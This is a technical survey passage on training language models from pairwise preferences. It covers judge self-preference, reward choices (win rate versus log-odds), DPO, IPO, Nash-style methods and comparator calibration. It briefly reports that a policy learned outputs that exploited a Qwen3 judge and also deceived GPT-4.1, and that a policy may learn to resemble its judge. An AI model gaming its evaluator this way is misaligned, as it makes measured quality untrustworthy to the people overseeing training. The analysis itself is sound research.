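Prompting a commercial model avoids the cost of training a judge, but the developer depends on the model's provider. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, tested whether open models could do the same job. They rebuilt Direct Nash Optimization, a method that trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In each of three rounds, the policy wrote five new answers per prompt, and the same unchanged judge rated these and an answer from a stronger model on a scale from 0 to 6.

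The table shows win rates against GPT-4o, corrected for answer length:

| Policy | Before training | GPT-4o as judge | Open judge | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.7% | 45.3% | 40.1% (Llama 3.1 70B) | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8% | 18.4% | 16.3% (Mistral Large 2) | 82% |

The Llama policy kept only 45% of its gain against an older version of GPT-4, while the Mistral policy kept all of its gain. So open judges can replace GPT-4o for rating answers, with some loss in measured performance. The researchers didn't record which model wrote the stronger answers in the runs with open judges. This matters because removing such answers lowered the win rate by 6.9 percentage points in a separate test.

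A rating of 6 against 5 is weaker evidence of a preference than 6 against 1, so the method uses only pairs whose ratings differ by a minimum margin. Changing this margin had little effect:

| Minimum margin | Pairs selected | Win rate against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 37.7% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 38.1% |

These runs used separate training code, with at most 2,000 steps per round. A run with a margin of 2 in the researchers' other code reached 43.9%, so differences between the two programs, or chance, mattered more than the margin. Every run discarded ties and treated all the selected pairs alike, so the sweep doesn't show that the size of a preference is irrelevant. A difference in ratings is also only a rough guide to the probability of winning.

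The experiments date from 2024, and every result comes from a single training run, so nobody knows how much the figures would vary between runs. In the main runs, GPT-4o wrote the stronger answers, rated the candidates and judged the final evaluation, where it was also one of the two opponents. The policy may therefore have learned to resemble GPT-4o as well as to answer better. Its answers also grew longer, from 1,375 to 7,506 characters for Mistral, and the researchers hadn't checked whether the length correction works for answers that long.

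### Do judges prefer their own work?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs more than their quality justifies. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported that recent models preferred their own output to better human work. The report, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. Since the human work was better, quality can't explain the preference. But a comparison with human work can't show whether a model favours its own output or AI output in general.

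Comparing a judge with other judges can help show whether it favours its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than outside judges ranked the same answers. The judges didn't know who had written each answer, and revealing the names reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding names offers little protection. The judges favoured answers from other models in their own family about as much as their own.

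More capable judges don't seem to be fairer. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 models, and according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), greater capability didn't reduce self-preference bias and sometimes made it worse.

Some measurements count ordinary mistakes as self-preference. A judge that can't solve a hard problem may find any wrong answer convincing, including its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore counts as self-preference only the extent to which a judge favours its own wrong answer more strongly than a wrong answer from a similarly capable model.

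Self-preference also depends on the task. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge selections, which removed differences in writing style, in a task with no correct answer. When authorship was hidden, the judges showed a small bias against their own selections instead of self-preference. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. Garg likewise found that judges favoured stories from their own model family only slightly. These results suggest that judges mostly respond to familiar style or content when names are hidden, so the bias should be strongest where models write in distinctive ways.

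A constant bias of this kind can cancel out in policy training. Suppose a judge adds 0.5 to the log-odds of any output from its own family. If both outputs come from the same policy, the judge treats them alike and the probability doesn't change. But if an output from the judge's family is compared with an equally good one from another family, the bonus raises its probability of being preferred from 0.50 to 0.62. Tsai and colleagues faced this problem because GPT-4o rated its own answers alongside the policy's. They partly compensated by requiring a margin of one point instead of two when the policy's answer beat GPT-4o's.

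The bonus doesn't cancel if some of the policy's outputs resemble the judge's writing more than others do. Training then rewards the resemblance, and a final evaluation by the same judge counts it as an improvement. A judge from another model family reduces this problem in the evaluation, but it may share other weaknesses with the training judge. For example, the outputs that one policy learned to write for a Qwen3 judge also deceived GPT-4.1.

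## Turning the probability into a reward or a training label

Suppose A beats B 75% of the time and the comparator correctly returns 0.75. How the training method uses this number still affects what the policy learns. The method can use the win probability minus 0.5 as a reward, which gives A 0.25 against B. It can instead use the log-odds, which are 1.10. Or it can skip rewards and treat 0.75 as a label that the policy's own probabilities should match.

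Both kinds of reward require an opponent. If the opponent produces only A and B, in any proportions, A's average reward exceeds B's by 0.25 when the reward is the win probability and by 1.10 when it is the log-odds.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

To see what these gaps do, we need to know which policy is best once the KL penalty applies. For a single prompt, training tries to maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

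Dividing by β and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

Σ π(y) ln( π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / π(y) )

Let Z be the sum of π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) over all outputs, and define

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The quantity to maximise is then ln Z minus the KL divergence of π from π*. ln Z doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is never negative, so the best policy is π*.

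A reward gap in A's favor therefore multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(gap / β). If the reference policy produces A and B equally often and β is 0.1, a gap of 0.25 multiplies the odds by about 12, and the best policy produces A 92% of the time. A gap of 1.10 multiplies the odds by about 60,000, and the best policy almost never produces B.

Part of that difference is only a matter of scale, and a larger β would remove it. The rest is not. The table uses β = 1 for log-odds and β = 0.228 for win probabilities, so that the two rewards agree when P is 0.75:

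| Probability that A beats B | A's share with win-probability reward | A's share with log-odds reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1 |

Win probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the odds of one output against another can rise by at most a factor of e^(1/β). Log-odds are unbounded, so if A always beats B, the gap between them is infinite and the best policy never produces B, however strong the penalty is.

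### Using the probability as a label

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the formula for π* in reverse. Any policy is the best policy for some reward, namely β ln(π/π_ref) plus a constant that is the same for every output to the prompt. The constant cancels when we subtract one output's reward from another's, which leaves

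h = β [ ln( π(A) / π_ref(A) ) − ln( π(B) / π_ref(B) ) ]

DPO treats h as the log-odds of A over B and applies the usual cross-entropy loss. With label t, that loss is lowest where σ(h) = t. A soft label of 0.75 therefore gives a target of h = 1.10, the same value the log-odds reward leads to. With a hard label of 1, the loss keeps falling as h grows, so there is no finite target.

Hard labels do no harm if many people label the same pair, because wins and losses then balance at h = 1.10. But most preference data contain very few labels per pair. If the true probability is 0.75 and a pair has three labels, all three agree 44% of the time, which makes the preference look certain.

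### ΨPO and its identity case

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, put these choices into one formula, which they call ΨPO. The policy maximises

E[ Ψ( P(y ≻ y' | x) ) ] − β · KL(π, π_ref)

where y comes from the policy, y' comes from a fixed opponent, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If Ψ turns probabilities into log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the best policy is the same as for DPO and for ordinary training on a reward model. If Ψ leaves the probability unchanged, the reward is the win rate. They call this case Identity Preference Optimization, or IPO.

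IPO can also learn from hard labels. For each recorded winner and loser, its loss is proportional to

( h − 1/2 )²

where h is now the gap between the winner and the loser. If A wins three times out of four, three quarters of the labels pull A's gap over B towards 0.5 and one quarter pull it towards −0.5. They balance at 0.25, exactly P − 1/2. A single label pulls h to 0.5, which overstates this preference but doesn't let it grow forever.

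| Method | Target for h when P = 0.75 | Target for h when P = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Win-probability reward, or IPO with many labels | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Log-odds reward, or DPO with a soft label | 1.10 | none |
| IPO with one label, won by A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| DPO with one label, won by A | none | none |

Azar and colleagues tested this with three outputs and one recorded comparison for each pair, in which a beat b, b beat c and a beat c. DPO put all its probability on a at every penalty strength they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference as the penalty grew. Azar and colleagues suggest that training on a reward model is less prone to this problem because the reward model never fits the labels perfectly, so its score gaps stay finite. Developers can get a similar effect with DPO by stopping early. The experiments used three or four abstract outputs and no language model, so they illustrate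 the mechanism but don't show how much it matters in practice.

Unbounded rewards can also let one extreme probability outweigh several moderate ones. In another test by Azar and colleagues, y₄ beats each of the three other outputs 75% of the time, while y₁ beats y₂ 99% of the time but loses to y₃ 75% of the time. With β = 0.1, IPO preferred y₄ and DPO preferred y₁. Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's preference to the 99% win rate.

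The concern is sound, but the example doesn't quite support it. Against an even mix of the four outputs, y₄ averages log-odds of 0.82 and y₁ only 0.60. Bradley–Terry scores fitted to balanced data would also put y₄ first, so DPO's choice probably came from how the pairs were sampled or from the training run. But if y₁ beat y₂ 99.9% of the time, its average log-odds would rise to 1.18, above y₄'s. Its win rate would rise only from 0.498 to 0.500, still well below y₄'s 0.69.

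The average score and the average win probability can rank policies differently even when Bradley–Terry scores are exactly right. Munos and colleagues give three outputs scores of 0, ln 9 and ln 2. A policy that produces the first output two thirds of the time and the second one third of the time has an average score of 0.73. A policy that always produces the third output has a lower average score, 0.69, but wins 50.5% of comparisons against the first policy. The disagreement matters only if something prevents the policy from always choosing the second output, which is best by either measure.

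### Choosing the opponent

The opponent can be a fixed policy (such as the model before this stage of training), the current policy, or a mixture of the two. If Bradley–Terry holds and nothing restricts the policy, the choice of opponent doesn't affect the final result, because the output with the highest score has the highest win rate against any opponent.

When preferences form a cycle, what the policy learns depends on its opponent. In the three-rater cycle, y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₁, each with probability 2/3. The best reply is y₃ to an opponent that always produces y₁, y₂ to one that always produces y₃, and y₁ to one that always produces y₂. A policy that always trains to beat its latest version could therefore keep cycling through the three outputs.

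Munos and colleagues therefore look for a policy that no other policy beats:

π* = the policy π with the highest value of min over π' of P(π ≻ π')

This is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing only its own strategy, and here both players use the same policy. For the cycle of three equally matched outputs, the equilibrium policy produces each output one third of the time. Any output then has a win rate of (1/2 + 2/3 + 1/3) / 3 = 1/2 against this policy, so no opponent can win more than half the time on average. A policy that always produced y₁ would lose two thirds of its comparisons with y₃.

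They argue that such a mixture reflects the diversity of raters better than a single winning output. In one of their examples, three groups of raters have preferences that together form a cycle. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the equilibrium produces the three outputs 35%, 35% and 30% of the time. Choosing the output that a reward model scores highest would give y₁ every time, or y₂ if the first group were slightly larger.

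The contrast is weaker in practice, because a KL penalty also makes a policy less sensitive to tiny score differences. The mixture also doesn't match outputs to users. Each user receives one output at random, so a user with a firm preference may get the wrong one.

### Nash-MD and the summarisation results

Nash-MD, the algorithm that Munos and colleagues propose, approaches the equilibrium in small steps. At step t, with step size η, it first pulls the current policy slightly towards the reference:

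m(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ)

It then raises the probability of outputs that do well against this mixture:

π_(t+1)(y) ∝ m(y) · exp( η · P(y ≻ m) )

The sign ∝ means that the program rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

The same cycle illustrates the update. Suppose the reference produces all three outputs equally often, η = 1 and β = 0.1. If the current policy's probabilities are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, the mixture's are 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. Against this mixture, y₁ wins 50% of the time, y₂ 46% and y₃ 54%. After the update, the policy's probabilities are about 0.48, 0.25 and 0.27. The policy has moved towards y₃, which beats y₁, the output it was producing too often.

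Munos and colleagues prove that with suitable step sizes, the last policy approaches the equilibrium of the game with a KL penalty. After T steps, the KL divergence between them is at most 8 / (β²(T + 1)). Many older algorithms guarantee convergence only for the average of all past policies, and storing many large language models is impractical. The bound is loose, since for β = 0.1 it is still 0.80 after 1,000 steps. The proof also assumes exact win rates and a separate adjustable probability for every output, which a neural network doesn't have.

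The neural version draws one summary from the current policy and another from an approximate mixture, and uses P − 1/2 as the reward. In experiments from 2023 and 2024, Munos and colleagues varied the weight of the starting model in that mixture. PaLM 2 Large, a bigger language model, then judged the trained policies' summaries:

| Opponent during training | Win rate against starting model | Win rate against reward-model policy |
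|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| Mixture, 12.5% starting model | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| Mixture, 37.5% starting model | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| Mixture, 75% starting model | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| Starting model only | 94.3% | 14.8% |

Training against the fixed starting model gave the weakest policy. It did worse than the others even against that model, so specialisation alone doesn't explain the result. One likely cause is that the policy soon won nearly every comparison, after which better summaries could hardly increase its reward.

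Mixing a small share of the starting model into the opponent gave the best results, but the experiments used the same settings for every opponent instead of tuning each method. The comparison with the reward-model policy also involves two different comparators, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the Nash objective.

In *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (INPO), Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) train against the current policy using only wins and losses. INPO uses a squared loss like IPO's, but keeps the new policy close to both the reference policy and the previous policy. It doesn't need to estimate each output's win rate, and its exact form also converges to the equilibrium.

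They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds and measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares answers with its own:

| Method | Reward model as comparator | Pairwise model as comparator |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, repeated each round | 28.3% | 28.5% |
| SPPO, trained on estimated win rates | – | 32.8% |
| INPO | 37.6% | 42.6% |

The method made a larger difference than the comparator. However, the experiment differed from the theory, which requires two answers drawn independently from the current policy. In each round, the researchers generated eight answers per prompt, used a tournament of 11 comparisons to find the best and the worst, and trained on those two. This provides clearer wins and losses, but it upsets the balance between labels that makes h settle at P − 1/2.

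### Direct Nash Optimization

Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, also approach the equilibrium by training against the current policy. The theoretical version of their method gives each output a reward r(y), its win rate against the current policy, and then uses a DPO-style loss with the soft label

t = σ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) )

For A and B, the win rates differ by 0.25, so the label is σ(0.25) = 0.56, although A wins 75% of the time. This gap is intentional, because the label is meant to move the policy's h to 0.25, as a win-probability reward would. But two win rates can differ by at most 1, so no label can exceed σ(1) = 0.73, even when one output always wins and the other always loses.

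Multiplying the rewards and the penalty strength by the same constant c leaves the best policy unchanged, because it depends only on their ratio. But the labels become more extreme. With c = 10, a gap of 0.25 gives a label of 0.92, and a gap of 0.6 gives 0.998.

Rosset and colleagues use this to justify hard labels in the practical version. A handful of samples is too few to measure win rates accurately, so the program labels the better output 1. After rescaling, this label is nearly right for large gaps, but a gap of 0.05 should get a label of only 0.62, so the program drops close pairs. A very large c would make hard labels suitable for small gaps too, but their analysis shows that the method would then need more data.

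The practical method is therefore repeated DPO on carefully chosen pairs, as Rosset and colleagues acknowledge. It loses the main advantage of a bounded reward, because a hard label gives no finite target for h. Training for at most one pass over each round's new pairs presumably limits the resulting harm.

One test of the filter used a single pass of ordinary DPO over a public data set. Training on all 63,000 pairs gave a win rate of 9.6% against GPT-4 Turbo. Training on only the 42,000 pairs whose scores differed by at least 1 point on a 10-point scale gave 11.6%. This supports dropping close pairs, although the gain could come as much from removing wrong labels as from making hard labels more suitable.

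The main experiments started from a 7-billion-parameter model. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo rated five of the policy's answers and one of its own. These are the AlpacaEval 2.0 results after training on the same set of prompts:

| Method | Win rate | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.0% | 10.8% |
| DPO on existing answers | 18.2% | 19.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo's answer always labeled the winner | 16.1% | 16.2% |
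| Only pairs that GPT-4 Turbo's answer won | 19.2% | 21.6% |
| Direct Nash Optimization | 25.0% | 22.6% |

Letting the policy's own answers win raised the uncorrected win rate by almost six points, but raised the corrected win rate by only one point. With ten times as many prompts and six rounds, the corrected win rate reached 33.1%, a gain of 22 points. The paper's headline gain is 26 points because it is calculated by subtracting an uncorrected starting figure from a corrected final one. Average answer length more than doubled, from 1,174 to 2,683 characters, and Rosset and colleagues regard the sudden growth in the first round as wasted effort.

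### Maximising log-odds instead

Zhang and colleagues, who designed GPM, took the opposite approach with General Preference Optimization (GPO), which maximises the average log-odds of beating an opponent, with the usual KL penalty. An answer that beats a single opponent 75% of the time gets a reward of 1.10. GPO generates several answers, averages each answer's log-odds against the group, and moves the log of the policy's probability for that answer by the average divided by β.

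They compared GPO with SPPO, which has the same kind of loss but uses win rates. This is the closest thing here to a direct test of the two rewards. The figures are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, starting from 23.1%:

| Comparator | Round 1, win rates | Round 1, log-odds | Round 3, win rates | Round 3, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, 2B | 32.0% | 34.0% | 40.0% | 42.2% |
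| GPM, 2B | 30.9% | 35.3% | 36.1% | 37.7% |
| Bradley–Terry, 8B | 32.2% | 36.3% | 42.6% | 40.4% |
| GPM, 8B | 33.5% | 36.0% | 39.5% | 39.0% |

After the first round, training on log-odds scored two to four points higher than training on win rates with every comparator. By the third round, it led with the smaller comparators and trailed with the larger ones. The early lead may exist only because log-odds are larger numbers and move the policy further in each round. With the 8B comparators, the corrected win rate fell between rounds two and three when training on log-odds but kept rising when training on win rates. With the 8B GPM, the policy's answers grew to 3,249 characters when trained on log-odds and 2,385 when trained on win rates. These results would fit a policy that moved too far, but four comparisons can't establish that.

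### Win probability against a strong answer

A reward that levels off can be useful. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) describes Pairwise-RL, a ByteDance method that rewards an answer with its probability of beating a stored answer to the same prompt. A pairwise model computes this probability with the two answers in each order and averages the results.

Suppose the log-odds that the policy's answer beats the stored one rise from 0 to 2 and then to 4. The win probability rises from 0.50 to 0.88 and then to 0.98, so the first improvement adds 0.38 to the reward and the second only 0.10. The ByteDance researchers argue that this directs training towards prompts where the outcome is still close, and reduces the reward for exploiting the comparator on prompts where the policy already wins. However, the curve also flattens at the other end, so a modest improvement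 to an answer far worse than the stored one adds almost nothing to the reward.

The stored answer therefore needs to be at a suitable level. The researchers generated n answers with the starting model and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. In tests on a smaller model, the trained policy's average score depended on n:

| Stored answer | Policy's average score |
|---|---|
| Single sample | 39.2 |
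| Worst of 5 | 40.1 |
| Best of 5 | 40.7 |
| Best of 30 | 41.7 |
| Best of 50 | 41.2 |

Choosing each stored answer from a larger number of samples helped, up to 30 samples. The researchers suspect that beyond 30, the highest scores increasingly reflected the reward model's errors. They attribute the poor result for single samples to the samples' uneven quality, which changes the meaning of a win from prompt to prompt. The differences are small, but the general pattern agrees with the weak result for training against a fixed starting model.

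On a 70-billion-parameter model, Pairwise-RL averaged 52.3 on ByteDance's internal tests, against 50.9 for standard training on scores. It did better on six of eight public benchmarks, such as GPQA's science questions (55.1 against 52.1), and worse on two, including the programming test LiveCodeBench (45.9 against 47.4). The pairwise model was also more accurate than the reward model on the company's own comparisons (69.5% against 65.8%), so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the bounded reward.

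### Does the choice of objective matter in practice?

Zhang and Ranganath prove that a sound evaluation must be a win rate. They also argue that developers should judge a training objective by whether every improvement in it raises the win rate and whether its best solution reaches the highest possible win rate.

Leaving aside the KL penalty, directly maximising a win rate meets both conditions. Maximising average log-odds also meets them if we measure success by log-odds. DPO fails the first. Suppose its data compare only A and B. Training can widen the gap between them while shifting probability from both to a bad output C that the data don't contain. This lowers both the loss and the win rate, so choosing the best version of a DPO policy by its loss is risky.

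Training the policy simply to imitate winning outputs fails both conditions. Zhang and Ranganath prove that its win rate against the original model is

1/2 + 2 · Var(q)

where q is an output's win rate against the original model and Var is the variance over that model's outputs, averaged over prompts. If the model produces A and B equally often, q is 0.625 for A and 0.375 for B. The variance is 0.0156, and the win rate rises only to 0.53. Always producing A would give 0.625. Imitation gains most if the original model's outputs differ widely in quality, so a developer can improve it by generating more varied outputs or by filtering more strictly.

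In experiments the theoretical advantages mostly disappeared. The researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on two sets of conversations. They used a separate judge as the source of true preferences, so they could give some policies a perfect comparator. They varied three things:

- the reward: win probability, its logarithm or log-odds
- the comparator: a Bradley–Terry model, a pairwise model or the true judge
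- the KL penalty: four strengths from 0.001 to 1

No reward, comparator or penalty was best in every experiment. Even using the true judge as the comparator didn't reliably help. On Anthropic's conversations, log-odds from the true judge produced win rates of 42% to 55% against the starting model, while log-odds from an imperfect Bradley–Terry model produced 55% to 70%. Several policies ended up worse than their starting model.

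The final training loss predicted the win rate much better than any of these choices. A rank correlation test gave p = 0.00008 for the loss and 0.13 for the penalty strength, and neither the reward nor the comparator showed a significant effect. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that the main obstacle is optimisation, that is, finding a policy that scores highly on the training objective. Some of the correlation between loss and win rate is unsurprising, since the two measure almost the same thing. But poor optimisation can clearly lower the win rate more than a slightly wrong objective does.

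The choice of reward may affect how reliably training works. On Anthropic's conversations, with all but the strongest penalty, every policy trained on win probabilities reached a win rate between 65% and 70%, while policies trained on log-odds ranged from 42% to 70%. On the other data set, results varied widely with both rewards, from 52% to 67% for win probabilities and from 44% to 67% for log-odds. Zhang and Ranganath recommend repeating the training from several random starting points and choosing the policy with the highest measured win rate.

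## Calibration: how it is measured and corrected, and what errors do to training

The expected calibration error (ECE) for pairs depends on whether the preferred item is listed first or second. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) stores the preferred item second in every pair, so every label is 1 and the paper's calibration plots cover only half the range of probabilities.

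Always listing the winner first can make the worse comparator look better calibrated. Suppose the better output in every pair has a 75% chance of winning, and one comparator correctly gives it 0.75 while another gives it 0.9. Their true expected calibration errors (ECEs) are 0 and 0.15. If we list the winner first and bin the probability each comparator gave it, every recorded outcome is a win. The correct comparator gave the winner 0.75 in three quarters of the pairs and 0.25 in the rest, so its measured ECE is 0.375. The overconfident one gave the winner 0.9 and 0.1 in those same pairs, so its measured ECE is 0.30.

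*RewardUQ* (2026) avoids the problem by including every comparison in both orders, with opposite labels. Putting the output with the higher probability first also avoids it.

### How well calibrated are reward models?

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports the ECE of three models with 32 billion parameters on RewardBench, after grouping their ratings into bad, normal and good:

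| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 baseline | 69.6% | 26.7% |
| Trained to predict a distribution over ratings | 81.0% | 10.6% |
| Also trained on quality labels | 90.9% | 5.2% |

The researchers conclude that quality labels prevent overconfidence, but the last model may be just as confident as the first and only more accurate. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. Average confidence would then be 96.3% for the first model and 96.1% for the last, assuming the accuracy and ECE columns describe the same predictions.

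Thies and colleagues tested Bradley–Terry reward models from the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, where each prompt has one correct answer and three wrong ones. They used the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two outputs:

P(answer i is best) = e^(r_i) / Σ_j e^(r_j)

The formula in Thies and colleagues' appendix leaves out the exponentials, presumably as shorthand. Calibration tracked accuracy most closely on safety and on spotting answers that miss the question, and least closely on mathematics and on following precise instructions. They suggest that a small slip in mathematics makes the whole answer wrong, so a model's confidence is a weaker sign of whether the answer is correct.

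The ECE of these probabilities doesn't measure calibration on pairs. In one of their examples, three outputs are equally good and a model correctly returns 1/2 for every pair. But it gives them probabilities of 5/12, 1/6 and 5/12 of being the best of the three, when each should be 1/3. A developer who trains on pairwise probabilities should therefore measure calibration on pairs.

### Temperature scaling

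The simplest correction is to divide the log-odds by a constant T, called the temperature. In terms of the probability p, this gives

p̃ = p^(1/T) / ( p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T) )

If A beats B 75% of the time but the comparator returns 0.9, its log-odds are ln 9 instead of ln 3, twice the correct value. Dividing the log-odds by a temperature T = 2 turns 0.9 into 0.75. A T below 1 corrects underconfidence.

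A developer chooses the temperature T by minimising the cross-entropy loss on human comparisons that the comparator wasn't trained on. For a reward model, temperature scaling amounts to dividing every score by T. This never changes which output is favoured, so accuracy stays the same.

More flexible maps exist. Platt scaling replaces the log-odds z with az + b, and beta calibration returns

g(p) = σ( a ln p + b ln(1 − p) + c )

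This flexibility can do harm when calibrating preferences. Swapping the outputs should turn g into 1 − g, which holds for all p only if b = −a and c = 0. The function then reduces to temperature scaling with T = 1/a. The extra terms can correct an order effect, but if the data always list the winner first, fitting them can produce a function that predicts the first output wins because of its position.

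### Calibrating a panel of judges

Combining several judges can create overconfidence even if each judge is well understood. Suppose judge k picks the better output with probability a_k and the judges' errors are independent. Each judge then contributes

ln( a_k / (1 − a_k) )

to the log-odds of the output it picks. A judge that is right 90% of the time contributes 2.20, and one that is right 70% of the time contributes 0.85. A judge that is right only 30% of the time contributes −0.85, so it is as informative as the 70% judge once we reverse its verdicts.

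Real judges often make the same mistakes. If two judges always agree and each is right 90% of the time, the probability that they are right is 0.9, but the formula gives 0.988 (log-odds of 4.39).

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) applied a version of this formula to 38 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs with objectively correct answers. The panel picked the right answer 74% of the time, but its average cross-entropy loss was 1.22, worse than the 0.69 from always returning 0.5. Temperature scaling lowered the loss to 0.55. It also reduced it from 0.41 to 0.23 on RewardBench and from 0.78 to 0.38 on LLMBar, a test of instruction following.

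Developers often keep only the most accurate judges. Without calibration this helped on JudgeBench, where the best five judges had an accuracy of 79% and a loss of 0.59. Li argues that it is usually better to keep the whole panel and calibrate it. With beta calibration fitted to half the pairs, the losses on the other half were:

| Benchmark | Judges | Whole panel | Best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 38 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
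| RewardBench | 104 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| RewardBench 2 | 174 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| LLMBar | 53 | 0.012 | 0.014 |

These losses are too low to be credible. On JudgeBench, beta calibration raised the accuracy of a simple majority vote from 70% to 100%, although the calibration's only input was the share of votes. If 30 of 38 judges choose A, that share is the same whether they are right or wrong, so no function of the share can distinguish the two cases.

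Most likely, the data coded the correct answer as 1 in every pair, and the map learned to return a value near 1. More flexible maps reached a loss of 0.001, the minimum under Li's limits on the probabilities. Li attributes this to overfitting, but overfitting normally worsens predictions on new pairs, and here those predictions were perfect.

Temperature scaling can't exploit one-sided labels, so its results are more trustworthy. Even after scaling, the whole JudgeBench panel has a higher loss (0.55) than the best three judges have without it (0.50). Li also proves that extra judges can't increase the loss if the combining rule is ideal, since such a rule can ignore a useless judge. But this doesn't settle whether a developer should keep weak judges when there are few labels for estimating each judge's reliability.

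### Estimating reliability without human labels

*Who can we trust?* estimates judges' reliability from their comparisons alone. Its model, BT-σ, gives all judges the same scores for the outputs but gives each judge its own scale:

log-odds of judge k for y over y' = (s − s') / σ_k

Here σ_k is a number for judge k, not the sigmoid function. If a judge's probabilities often contradict one another, no set of scores fits them well. The best fit then gives that judge a large σ_k and less influence on the scores.

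The researchers tested eight open models with up to 9 billion parameters on summaries (SummEval) and dialogue replies (Topical-Chat). The table shows the rank correlation with human scores, averaged over four qualities:

| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of winning | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| Bradley–Terry, winners only | 0.473 | 0.573 |
| Bradley–Terry, probabilities | 0.494 | 0.585 |
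| The same, with a fitted temperature for each judge | 0.502 | 0.584 |
| BT-σ | 0.505 | 0.598 |
| BT-σ, winners only | 0.483 | 0.602 |

BT-σ did slightly better than temperature scaling, even though the temperatures were fitted to human labels from the test data. The earlier finding that a single judge's verdicts can rank outputs better than its probabilities held for six of the eight judges. Uniform overconfidence can't explain this if the probabilities are otherwise consistent, because it would only stretch the scores without changing their order. The researchers attribute it to contradictions among the probabilities, which partly average out when the judges are pooled.

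BT-σ can't replace calibration against human judgments. Doubling every score and every σ_k leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the method can't detect when the whole panel is overconfident. Also, if two judges rank outputs identically but one gives log-odds twice as large, the more confident judge gets half the other's σ_k and therefore more influence. The tests measured rankings, so they don't show whether the combined probabilities are calibrated.

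### What an overconfident comparator does to a policy

Suppose again that A beats B 75% of the time, the comparator returns 0.9, and the starting policy produces both equally often. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the odds of A by exp(reward gap / β). With β = 0.5:

| Reward | Correct gap | A's share | Overconfident gap | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1.10 | 90.0% | 2.20 | 98.8% |
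| Win rate against the starting policy | 0.25 | 62.2% | 0.40 | 69.0% |

In this example, overconfidence with the log-odds reward raises the policy's true win rate against the starting policy from 0.600 to 0.622, because A really is better. But it also increases the KL divergence from 0.37 to 0.63 and makes B almost disappear, even if a quarter of users prefer it.

Doubling all the log-odds has the same effect as halving β, because the best policy depends only on the ratio of the rewards to β. A developer who tries several values of β and keeps the one that works best has already corrected for the doubling, perhaps without knowing it.

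That correction isn't exact when the reward is a win probability. Doubling the log-odds multiplies P − 1/2 by 1.92 when the true probability is 0.60, by 1.60 when it is 0.75, and by only 1.02 when it is 0.99. Close comparisons therefore gain influence relative to clear ones, and changing β can't fully correct this.

### Errors that vary by topic

A comparator can be overconfident on some topics and underconfident on others, yet have a low overall ECE. Suppose it returns 0.75 for pairs of mathematical answers and for pairs of poems, but the true probabilities are 0.9 for the mathematical answers and 0.6 for the poems. If the test data contain equal numbers of each, the favoured outputs win 75% of the time and the ECE is zero.

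With a log-odds reward and β = 0.5, the policy would produce the better output 90% of the time on both topics. It should do so 98.8% of the time for mathematics and 69.2% for poetry. Training therefore changes the policy too little on mathematics, where one answer is clearly better, and too much on poetry, where tastes differ. Neither a new β nor a single temperature fixes both errors, but they can be detected by measuring the ECE separately for each topic.

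Errors in the size of a preference can also make the policy favour the wrong output if they vary between outputs for the same prompt. Suppose C beats a plain answer 75% of the time because it is more accurate, and D beats the same answer 70% of the time because it is better written. If Bradley–Terry holds, C beats D 56% of the time. But if a reward model doubles the log-odds for differences in writing and not for differences in accuracy, D's log-odds lead over the plain answer grows from 0.85 to 1.69. C's lead is only 1.10, so the policy will favour D.

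### When size matters less

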